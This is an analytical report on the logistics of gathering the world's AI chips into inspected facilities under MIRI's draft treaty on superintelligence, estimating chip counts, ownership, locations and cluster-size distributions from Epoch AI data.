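# Locating, moving and housing the world's AI accelerators: the logistics of consolidation

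## What consolidating AI chips would involve

Chip consolidation is a proposed form of arms control for artificial intelligence. Governments would bring the specialized processors that train and run AI models into declared facilities, where inspectors could check how they were being used. No government has tried it. The fullest version comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In November 2025, four of them published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of AI training runs and monitor the world's AI chips. The researchers concede that the political will for this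 does not yet exist.

The proposal would also involve moving a very large amount of equipment. AI chips sit in heavy machines with unusual electricity and cooling requirements, and a machine moved out of one building can't be used until another building can power and cool it.

### The hardware and its units

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built mainly for training and running AI models. Training sets a model's internal numbers, and running the finished model is called inference. AI chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which cost around $30,000 in mid-2025, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home.

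H100s usually come eight to a server, a metal chassis that also holds ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Servers slide into a rack, a tall cabinet that supplies them with power and network connections. Some newer products are sold as rack-scale systems instead of separate servers. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, is a cabinet of 72 accelerators that operates as one machine. A cluster is a set of accelerators on a fast network, working on the same jobs. It can fill a single cabinet or several halls. A data center is the building that houses this equipment, with its electrical substation and cooling plant. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and use as much power as a small city.

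Because chips differ so much in speed, the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing capacity. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, which the MIRI draft sets at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. To compare chips that work in other number formats, the draft multiplies operations per second (in trillions) by the length of the numbers in bits. For the H100, that gives 990 × 16 = 15,840. A chip with twice that score counts as two H100-equivalents.

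IT power is the power that a facility's computing equipment draws. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. A site that takes 12 megawatts from the grid to run 10 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.2, and the other 2 megawatts go to cooling and electrical losses. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, roughly equate a 10-megawatt facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a kilowatt each, more than the chip's own 700 watts because the equipment around it also needs power.

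### Why inspectors would need to reach the chips

The case for consolidation starts from the cap on training, which restricts what chips may compute. Outsiders can see very little of that computation. Satellites can show a building, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model.

Chips could in principle send monitoring data over a network, but MIRI's researchers do not trust today's chips to do this because owners have physical access to them and could tamper with them. Current chips have no location-tracking firmware, and owners could refuse to install an update that added it. Scher and colleagues conclude that, short of destroying chips, gathering them into declared facilities is the only feasible option at present. Inspections need no new technology. In the basic version described in Scher and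 Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), foreign inspectors visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.

The argument so far supports declaring chips and admitting inspectors, but not moving chips. The case for moving them also depends on inspectors being too scarce to watch thousands of scattered server rooms at once. That is plausible, but it means the amount of moving depends on how many inspectors governments are willing to pay for. The draft treaty leaves the amount open. It prohibits countries from spreading their chips over so many places that monitoring becomes infeasible, and its technical agency, the Coalition Technical Body, can tell them to consolidate further.

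A second motive for consolidation is the ability to switch everything off. If the agency cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the draft requires the operator to power them down while inspectors confirm that they stay down. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls this a last resort because it sacrifices the economic value of running existing models. Shutting chips down is much easier at a few large sites, where an operator can cut the power to every chip from one point. Concentrated chips are also easier for other countries to disable if a government breaks the agreement.

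Scher and colleagues argue that old chips are worth consolidating even though new production will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A hidden stock large enough for a dangerous training run stays large enough, however small its share of the world total becomes.

### The terms of Article V

Article V of the draft, on consolidation, applies to covered clusters. A covered cluster is any set of AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, if the chips share a location, have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together over a network. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify, but two do not, because they total exactly 16. A single GB200 NVL72 cabinet is well over the threshold.

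The number 16 comes from the training limits. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Suppose 16 H100s work on 8-bit numbers, which doubles their speed, and achieve half of that speed in practice. They then perform 16 × 990 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10^16, operations per second. At that rate they need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. Anyone below the threshold could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily, but breaking the ban would take much longer.

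Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would exempt nearly all private individuals but not universities. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The threshold may also fall. The draft's commentary mentions 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later threshold, and MIRI has already tightened the definition once. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s, to hinder people who might train a model across many small sites over the internet. Clusters of chips with a lot of memory for their speed will reach the memory limit first. Each tightening brings more small sites under the rule.

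For governments and owners of covered clusters, the main obligations are these:

- Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each country locates, inventories and consolidates its covered clusters. By the same deadline it files a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, which it then updates at least every 90 days.
- Anyone planning to move AI chips, at home or across a border, needs the agency's approval, and the government must give it at least 14 days' notice. Inspectors may watch the move. In an emergency the chips can go first and the paperwork can follow.
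- Inspectors must be able to reach every site. The draft's example of an acceptable journey is 12 hours or less from an airport with scheduled international flights.
- Countries aim to keep AI chips apart from other computers, apart from the machines that support them.
- Broken and surplus chips count as working chips until the agency certifies their destruction.

Some of these provisions are firmer than others, and the 12-hour journey is only an illustration. The separation of AI chips from other computers draws on START I, the 1991 nuclear treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make monitoring easier. But operators often run both kinds of computer in the same building, and the commentary acknowledges that separating them may cause more trouble than it saves. A strict reading of the clause would require operators to move equipment out of large mixed sites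 that could otherwise stay as they are.

The text sets a firm limit of 120 days, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that gathering the chips could take longer if receiving sites, the monitored facilities that take in chips from elsewhere, first have to add capacity. Under the rule on broken chips, these need the same inventory and custody as working ones, and someone has to store them until an inspector signs them off.

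### Which chips would stay and which would move

Consolidation can mean either registering chips where they are or physically moving them, and the two operations have very little in common. Registration requires the owner to declare the site and inspectors to install cameras and seals.

An appendix to the draft divides chip clusters by size. A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can become a monitored facility in place if its operator can install the necessary security and monitoring equipment. Otherwise, its chips must be moved. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents must go to a manageable number of secured sites. The draft does not specify what happens between 1,000 and 10,000, a range that runs from large university machines to mid-sized commercial data halls. The number of chips that would be moved depends heavily on where a final text set the cutoff within that range.

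Owners would keep ownership of their chips after relocation and could go on using them remotely for permitted work. Scher and colleagues don't consider this a great burden, since cloud customers already work this way. That seems right for a startup whose engineers never see the machines, but it is less convincing for a hospital or a defense contractor that bought its own servers to keep its data on the premises. The draft suggests that governments buy the hardware from owners who would rather be rid of it, and it mentions cheap electricity as an incentive for the rest. In the United States, the government could also take chips by eminent domain, with compensation.

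### Chips that inspectors could monitor from afar

The main alternative to consolidating chips is to build monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes one design, in which a separate security processor shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. If rival governments trusted the enclosure, a chip could stay almost anywhere.

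They do not have such a chip yet. MIRI takes its development times from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote for the Washington think tank CNAS. Aarne and colleagues point out that makers of commercial chip security do not normally design it to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, such as a government hiding a training run. For states that might cheat in secret but would face severe consequences if caught, they estimated that an ideal solution would take two to five years to develop, and that weaker versions were possible in months. Writing for MIRI more than a year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress, so they counted the two to five years from their own date of writing.

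Development is only part of the wait, because the mechanism then has to reach the chips. Aarne, Fist and Withers thought that replacing the stock with new, secure chips might take four years. MIRI's researchers hope that technicians could retrofit old ones in one to two years. If deployment starts only when development ends, the totals are:

- with retrofitting, 2 + 1 to 5 + 2, or three to seven years;
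- with replacement, 2 + 4 to 5 + 4, or six to nine years.

The retrofit estimate assumes that someone is already tracking the chips. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect governments would have to register AI chips that lack the security processor. Remote monitoring could therefore make it unnecessary to move the chips, but someone would still have to find and inventory them.

As a middle course, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose in *Verification for International AI Governance* to install purpose-built verification hardware in existing data centers, alongside one mutually verified facility that would check computations without exposing their contents. They are less optimistic than MIRI about the present, judging that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. MIRI's draft relies on inspectors with physical access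 to start at once, and on powering down any chips whose use they cannot verify. Simpler tools may come sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists a new location check that times a chip's replies to trusted servers and disturbs the owner far less than a visit. It would help with the inventory but would not show what a chip is computing.

The choice between consolidation and remote monitoring therefore depends largely on how soon a government needs assurance. A government that wanted it within months would have to work with existing chips, while one that could wait most of a decade might be able to rely on remote monitoring without moving any servers.

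### A reference batch of one million chips

Hardly anyone has worked out how to move and house the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found chip consolidation only in MIRI's. They adopt it for their own scheme, but they study whether inspectors could find hidden chips rather than how to transport or house declared ones. Barnett lists consolidation as one element of a plan but concentrates on what might make the plan impossible. Harack and colleagues discuss a shared data center as a verification tool but don't explain how other owners' chips would be moved into it. The MIRI draft gives the most detail. It calls for governments to prepare receiving sites and train staff in advance, and for inspectors to accompany major transfers, but it doesn't estimate the vehicles, labor or receiving-site power this would require.

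The calculations use a reference batch of one million H100s in 125,000 servers of eight. This is not a forecast of how many chips would move. The batch is about a twentieth of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite from the research group Epoch AI. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $30 billion. They would draw 1,000,000 × 700 watts = 700 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers or any cooling.

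Some costs grow with the number of chips in the batch, and others with the number of sites they come from. If every site held 1,000 chips, crews would have to visit 1,000 sites to collect one million chips, or 125,000 servers. If every site held three servers, the smallest H100 cluster of this kind that the draft covers, they would have to visit about 41,700 sites (125,000 ÷ 3).

For any one chip the work runs through seven stages:

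1. Find: authorities learn that the chip exists and where it is.
2. Decide: they register the site in place or order a move.
3. Remove: technicians shut the server down, disconnect it and take it out of the rack.
4. Transport: carriers pack it and take it to the receiving site under a record of custody.
5. Power: the receiving site supplies enough electricity.
6. Cool: the receiving site carries away the heat.
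7. Restart: technicians install, connect and test the server and return it to service.

The turnaround time is the number of days between a chip's shutdown and its return to service. Power and cooling at the receiving site have to be prepared early, even though the chips use them only after the move, because without them the site can only store the chips.

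## How many accelerators exist, who owns them and where they are

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database is the fullest public count of the world's AI chips. The research group compiles it from company accounts, press reports and analysts' estimates, and last updated it on November 24, 2026.

### Chips, capacity and power

The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the capacity sold by the end of that year at about 20 million H100-equivalents. The two figures match only because current chips that each count as about two and a half H100s happen to offset older, weaker ones.

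Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the power draw of the chips alone at over 10 gigawatts when their total capacity was a little over 15 million H100-equivalents. At the same rate, 20 million would draw about 10 × 20 ÷ 15 = 13.3 gigawatts. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so data centers with every chip installed and running would need about 27 gigawatts, which is close to the peak demand of New York State.

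Two stocks of accelerators with the same computing capacity can differ widely in chip count and power draw. Nvidia slowed down its H20 chip to comply with US export rules and sold it in China. The quarterly rows in a sales table that Epoch AI compiled in January 2026 add up to about 1.5 million H20s. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, they have a combined capacity of 224,000 H100-equivalents, the same as about 89,000 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. A treaty based on capacity would treat the two stocks as equal, but a trucking company would have 17 times as many chips to carry if it moved the H20s. The H20s draw 600 megawatts at 400 watts each, while the B300s draw 124 megawatts at 1,400 watts each.

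Epoch AI and the MIRI draft calculate H100-equivalents differently. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, while the MIRI draft multiplies speed by the length of the numbers in bits. The two methods usually agree, because most chips run twice as fast on numbers half as long. But for a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the 16-bit speed unadjusted, which gives the chip half the score it would get under the draft. This affects few recent chips, but an operator with many older ones could fall below the draft's threshold by Epoch AI's method and above it by the draft's own.

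All of these totals are a year old. A rough projection to the end of 2026 goes as follows:

- Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company, gives about 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the fourth quarter of 2025.
- Quarterly sales of capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, Epoch AI estimates, which is a factor of 1.26 per quarter. The four quarters of 2026 then come to 5.7 + 7.1 + 8.9 + 11.3 = 33 million, and the total to 20 + 33 = 53 million.
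- If the average chip sold in 2026 counted for 2.2 H100s, the 33 million correspond to 15 million chips. If the makers shipped no more chips per quarter than in 2025, about 2.5 million, the number is 10 million.
- Current Nvidia and Google chips draw 400 to 550 watts per H100-equivalent. At 500 watts, the additions draw 16.5 gigawatts.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 20 million | 30–35 million |
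| H100-equivalents | 20 million | 53 million |
| Rated power of the chips | 13 GW | 30 GW |
| Total power of their data centers | 27 GW | 60 GW |

Two other figures fit the projection. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year, and the same growth would turn 20 million into 52 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of data centers puts the typical cost of a gigawatt of facility power at $30 billion. At that price, the extra 33 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion, roughly the annual rate that Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach in 2026.

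On this projection, the chips sold in 2026 account for about 60% of the world's capacity but less than half of its chips. Most chips are older and less powerful than the ones that would matter most to a treaty.

### From revenue to chips

Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI mostly estimates sales by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia reports its revenue from computing products every quarter, and the total from February to October 2025 was $111 billion. According to the *Methodology* for the sales database, Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using what Nvidia tells investors, and divides each part by an average price. For 2025, it assumes $22,000 to $30,000 for an H100 or its successor, the H200, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a chip in a GB200 system.

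Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million newer Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. The model's estimates for the same shipments are 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its Blackwell estimate is 15% low, probably because the model assigns some revenue to the wrong generation or assumes too high a price, but its total of 6.84 million is close to Huang's 7 million.

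Huang's figure for Blackwell was 6 million "GPUs", but he was counting dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Each Blackwell package contains two dies, so Epoch AI halves the figure to 3 million packages. The GB200 "superchip" adds another possible unit, since it is a board that joins two Blackwell packages to one ordinary processor. One NVL72 cabinet therefore holds 36 superchips, 72 packages or 144 dies, and people in the industry have called all three GPUs or chips. The draft treaty requires governments to register quantities, so two inspectors who count different units could file totals for the same room that differ by a factor of four. The package is the sensible unit to count when planning a move.

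The evidence for the other makers is thinner. Google buys most of its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's accounts and the price of a TPU from production costs and profit margins. Amazon has disclosed a volume for its Trainium2 chip. Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates for Huawei.

Most of the 90% intervals for individual chips run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The world total should be somewhat more accurate, since errors for different chips partly cancel out and Nvidia's disclosures narrow the estimate for about half the units. But Epoch AI's *Changelog* shows that a single maker's figure can change a lot. In March 2026 Epoch cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's disclosure into account. An estimate can also be about right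 for the number of chips, and so for the trucks needed to move them, but well off for computing capacity. In January 2026 Epoch raised its estimate of the total computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%, because Google had switched to newer models faster than Epoch had assumed.

### Chips that the count misses or misplaces

Epoch AI tracks the largest designers of dedicated accelerators. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, which it says are made in far smaller numbers than Google's or Amazon's. It also leaves out Nvidia's gaming cards, which some AI developers use, and makers' unsold stock. Coverage begins in 2022 for Nvidia and later for the rest, so older chips are missing. These older chips add little capacity, but anyone clearing out a university machine room would still have to deal with them.

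The researchers do not subtract chips that have broken or that owners have retired, so their total is slightly too high for most purposes. It is close to right for consolidation, because the MIRI draft also covers broken and surplus chips, and only those that owners have already scrapped should be subtracted. The total includes smuggled chips, because Nvidia recorded their sale, but lists them under the wrong owner.

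The largest gap is between chips sold and chips running. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, and the hardware may not reach a working data center for months. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running if the delay is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and "within weeks" by the end of the year. This suggests the shorter delay, although CoreWeave's figures don't include time at the server assembler.

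So between a fifth and two-fifths of the capacity was at assemblers, in transit, in warehouses or waiting for installation. A consolidation program would not have to shut down or unbolt these chips, and carriers could deliver them straight to a receiving site. But they draw no power and give off no heat, so an inventory that started from known data centers would miss them.

### Makers and owners

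By late 2025, Nvidia had made about half of all the chips and over 66% of the capacity, so its average chip was about twice as powerful as the average chip from other makers. Google was second, and its TPUs accounted for about 22% of new capacity in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi. AMD and Amazon had about 5% each and Huawei 3%.

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. TPUs account for nearly 4 million of these. Meta held about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world total.

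These shares are less certain than the totals. Nvidia has told investors that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue, but it does not publish each customer's share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data therefore uses analysts' estimates and checks them against what Microsoft and Meta spend on equipment.

This concentration makes registration easier, because five companies could account for most of the world's capacity from their own records. The remainder is harder to account for. Subtracting the hyperscalers and China leaves 100 − 71 − 5 = 24%, or about 4.8 million H100-equivalents. Part of it belongs to known large owners such as CoreWeave and xAI, the AI developer now owned by SpaceX, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. The small clusters that the draft treaty would move are presumably concentrated in this part of the market,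 which has the poorest data.

Developers and outside investors sometimes own a data center jointly with the technology company that runs it, and the chips may be collateral for a loan. A government that ordered the chips moved could have to deal with a lender as well as the operator.

The companies that use accelerators often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from cloud companies. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI puts at 10 to 15% of the capacity then running. This is changing. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom delivered TPUs to Anthropic as well as Google and shipped the first chip designed by OpenAI, according to Broadcom's chief executive in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Google owned nearly all TPUs in 2025, but counting them all as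 Google's would now make an inventory inaccurate.

### Countries

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page lists an October 2026 estimate of where the chips are, which uses customs records and Chinese production data. The estimate is that 72% of all AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves 18% for everywhere else. The 72% is not the same capacity as the hyperscalers' 71%, because the hyperscalers have many data centers abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

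China's 10% is about twice the share that Chinese companies own. Most of the gap comes from smuggled chips, which the ownership data leave out. Chinese companies own just over 5% of 20 million H100-equivalents, or about 1.1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents brings the total to 1.76 million, or 9%. The customs estimate also runs into 2026, and the remaining difference is well within the error of either method. Neither figure includes chips abroad that Chinese companies rent through the cloud.

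The Chinese figures are less reliable than the American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) charts AI clusters using data from Epoch AI, and treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because outsiders can verify so few of the systems.

China's share is also much larger in chips than in capacity. In Epoch AI's January table, the Nvidia models made for China and Huawei's Ascend chips total 3.0 million chips, about 15% of the world's total, with a capacity of 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about 5% of the world's capacity. To move a given amount of capacity, a Chinese program would have to handle nearly three times as many chips as the world average. Including the smuggled Nvidia chips would change that ratio only somewhat.

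For consolidation, location matters more than ownership. The draft treaty makes each country responsible for its own clusters, and only the country where a building stands can order an inspection or the removal of chips. Finland would be responsible for registering a Google data center there, whatever Google had agreed with Washington. Ownership still helps in finding chips, because the owner has the purchase records, and in deciding whom to compensate. Who uses the chips matters least. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers can work on these machines from anywhere, so a cluster's location does not determine who benefits from it.

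An agreement between the United States and China would cover 82% of the capacity. If the same shares hold for the projected stock at the end of 2026, the other 18% comes to 53 million × 0.18 = 9.5 million H100-equivalents, almost half of what the world had a year earlier. Scher and colleagues' standard is the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and by that standard the other countries have far too many to leave for later.

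Customs records can show which country a chip is in, but not which building. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's database of data centers covered an estimated 46% of operating capacity, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

### Growth during a 120-day program

The stock would keep growing while officials counted it. The capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months. That is slower than in 2023, when quarterly additions grew about sixfold in a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had just begun to ship.

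Growth in the number of chips is less steady. In the January table, makers shipped 2.5 million chips in the last quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million in the third quarter of 2025, an increase of 9%. Over the same period, the capacity shipped per quarter doubled from 1.9 to 3.9 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about 780,000 of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 and about 800,000 a year later, while the capacity of those shipments rose from 0.8 to 2 million H100-equivalents. The 800,000 was also 65% more than in the previous quarter, so shipments in any one quarter could be well above or below the trend.

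If production continued at the rate projected for the end of 2026, the arrivals during the draft treaty's 120 days would be:

- capacity: 11.3 million per quarter × 120 ÷ 92 days = 14.7 million H100-equivalents;
- chips, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each: 14.7 ÷ 2.5 = 5.9 million;
- rated power, at 500 watts per H100-equivalent: 7.4 gigawatts, or about 15 gigawatts for the data centers that house them.

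The number of chips is the weakest of these figures. If quarterly shipments had stayed near 2.5 million, only 3.3 million chips would arrive. If Amazon's and Huawei's weaker chips brought the average down to 2 H100-equivalents per chip, 7.4 million would arrive. Even the lowest figure is more than three times the reference batch. With 5.9 million arrivals on top of a stock of 35 million, a register that was complete on the first day would be missing about one chip in seven by the last day.

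Chips would keep arriving even if production stopped on the first day. With a delay of one quarter between sale and operation, about 4.5 million chips (11.3 ÷ 2.5) would already be sold but not yet running. A government could keep new chips from adding to the work by sending them directly to monitored facilities, but only if those facilities had enough power to run them. Otherwise the new chips would compete with the relocated ones for space.

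## How the chips are divided among sites, and how many would have to move

The number of chips that would have to move depends on how they are spread across buildings. If most of the world's capacity is in a few hundred large data centers, inspectors could register it in place. If much of it is in server rooms at companies and universities, crews would have to collect millions of chips from tens of thousands of addresses. The large sites are now fairly well documented, but estimates for the small ones, whose chips the draft treaty would move, are mostly extrapolated.

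### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 99 AI data centers with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that these sites make up 46% of the world's operating capacity. A single entry can include several buildings up to about 10 kilometers apart, so it may need more than one team of inspectors.

The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceX's AI division, with about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Three days earlier, Epoch AI had put it at 1,112,000. Stargate Abilene in Texas, which Oracle owns and OpenAI uses, is second with 1,019,000. The next three sites, owned by Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, have 770,000 to 820,000 each.

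These five sites hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents on 4.4 gigawatts of IT power, or 0.91 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same ratio, all 99 sites would hold about 17 million on their 15.7 gigawatts. If that is 46% of the operating total, the total is about 37 million. This is roughly consistent with the projected stock of 53 million at the end of 2026, of which 42 million would be running if installation takes one quarter and 33 million if it takes two.

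The largest sites hold most of the computing capacity in a site-by-site list that Epoch AI compiled in June 2026. By the middle of that month, about 27 sites had each reached 100,000 H100-equivalents, and together they held 7.5 million. Another 14 sites held between 30,000 and 100,000 each, for a total of 0.9 million. The list has no smaller operating sites because Epoch AI mostly looks for the biggest ones first, and it warns that the many data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount.

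China's largest sites are much smaller than America's. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page puts Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at about 7% of the size of Colossus 2, or roughly 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the figure used for Colossus 2. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in early 2026. A rule that let only the very largest campuses keep their chips would therefore fall much harder on China than on the United States.

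### Who might own the small clusters

Hyperscalers probably have few clusters small enough to move. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that they usually put thousands of AI chips in one data center, even chips that only run finished models. That leaves the companies and institutions that are neither hyperscalers nor in China. They held 24% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, or about 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

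A good part of that 24% is also in large sites. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership says the most important group is probably the neoclouds, newer cloud companies that specialize in AI. The largest, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data center capacity, or about 850,000 H100-equivalents at a kilowatt each. The two Colossus sites held another 560,000 at the end of 2025. Subtracting both leaves 4.8 − 0.85 − 0.56 = 3.4 million, or 17% of the world total at the time.

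The 17% has to cover everyone else:

- dozens of other neoclouds, such as Nebius, Nscale and Lambda;
- projects backed by governments outside the United States, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 but which companies mostly own, so they overlap with the neoclouds;
- businesses that buy their own chips for control or data privacy;
- national laboratories and universities.

Some of the public machines are large. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had 22% of the computing performance of the 200,000-chip Colossus in early 2025, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. It could stay where it is under the draft treaty. Governments and universities together owned about 15% of the capacity in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset. Their true share is probably lower, because they publish details of their machines more readily than companies do.

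Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents hold at most roughly 17% of the world's capacity, plus whatever small clusters exist in China. That figure assumes all of these owners' chips are in such clusters. The real share must be much lower, since many neoclouds and government-backed projects run thousands of chips at a site.

### A Pareto distribution of cluster sizes

To estimate how quickly governments could register the world's clusters, Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which they fit to the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* data. In this distribution, small clusters are common and large ones are rare. The number of clusters larger than size s is proportional to s^−a, so a larger exponent a means the numbers fall faster as size increases. Wealth and city sizes often follow roughly this pattern.

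The exponent of the cluster-size distribution determines how capacity is divided between small and large clusters. If it is 1, clusters a tenth of the size are ten times as common, so every tenfold range of sizes holds the same total capacity. Colossus 2 is about 92,000 times the draft's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, a range of 4.96 tenfold steps. The range from 16 to 1,000 H100-equivalents covers 1.80 of those steps, so clusters under 1,000 would hold 1.80 ÷ 4.96 = 36% of the capacity.

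If the exponent is 0.7, clusters a tenth of the size are only five times as common (10^0.7 = 5), so each step down holds half as much capacity as the one above it. For any exponent other than 1, the share of capacity in clusters under 1,000 is:

(1,000^(1−a) − 16^(1−a)) ÷ (1,475,000^(1−a) − 16^(1−a))

With a = 0.7, this comes to (7.9 − 2.3) ÷ (70.9 − 2.3) = 8%. The result depends much less on the size of the largest site than on the exponent. Using the earlier figure of 1.1 million for Colossus 2 changes the results from 36% and 8% to 37% and 9%.

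The table shows the share of capacity in each range for four exponents. The last column gives the number of clusters if the exponent is 0.7 and the total is 53 million H100-equivalents.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | a = 1 | a = 0.85 | a = 0.7 | a = 0.6 | Clusters at a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1,000 | 36% | 19% | 8% | 4% | 45,000 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 20% | 17% | 12% | 8% | 2,100 |
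| 10,000 to 100,000 | 20% | 24% | 23% | 21% | 420 |
| Over 100,000 | 24% | 41% | 57% | 67% | 90 |

On these figures, raising the exponent from 0.7 to 1 more than quadruples the capacity in clusters under 1,000, from 4.4 million to 19 million H100-equivalents. Nobody can plan the trucks, crews or receiving sites without knowing roughly which exponent is correct.

### Which exponent fits

The large sites fairly clearly rule out an exponent of 1. In June, sites above 100,000 held about 90% of the capacity in Epoch AI's list. If that is still true, they contain at least 0.9 × 46% = 41% of the world's operating capacity, and the true share is higher because the list is incomplete. An exponent of 1 predicts only 24%. Even if Epoch AI's coverage were 30%, the bottom of its 90% interval, these sites would hold 27%. An exponent of about 0.85 gives 41%, so 0.85 is a reasonable upper limit. At that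 exponent, clusters under 1,000 hold 19% of the capacity, close to the ceiling from the ownership data.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* also points to a low exponent. Its researchers did not measure small clusters, but they expected the vast majority of AI chips to be in systems large enough for their dataset, which in March 2025 meant at least 2,000 H100-equivalents. The largest system then had 200,000 chips. Clusters too small to include would have held half of the world's capacity with an exponent of 1, and a fifth with an exponent of 0.7.

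An exponent of about 0.7 therefore seems a fair working value, though it may be somewhat high. It implies that clusters under 1,000 hold 8% of the world's capacity, almost half of the 17% that belongs to the smaller owners. With an exponent of 0.6, they would hold about a quarter of that 17%. The estimates below use 0.7, with 0.6 and 0.85 as the low and high cases.

All of this rests on very little data about small clusters. The *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the capacity that meets its definition. It includes only systems with at least 1% of the performance of the leading one, so the minimum size rises as the leader grows, and it passed 1,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Coverage is also uneven, with 43% of Meta's chips, less than 4% of Google's TPUs and none of Apple's chips included. A curve fitted to these machines might describe large clusters well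 and still be badly wrong about server rooms. Eight-chip servers at hospitals, banks and physics departments come from different budgets and serve different purposes, so there is no particular reason to expect their numbers to continue the trend.

Sales records would be much better evidence than any curve. Until a government collects them, the figures for small clusters could easily be too high or too low by a factor of two.

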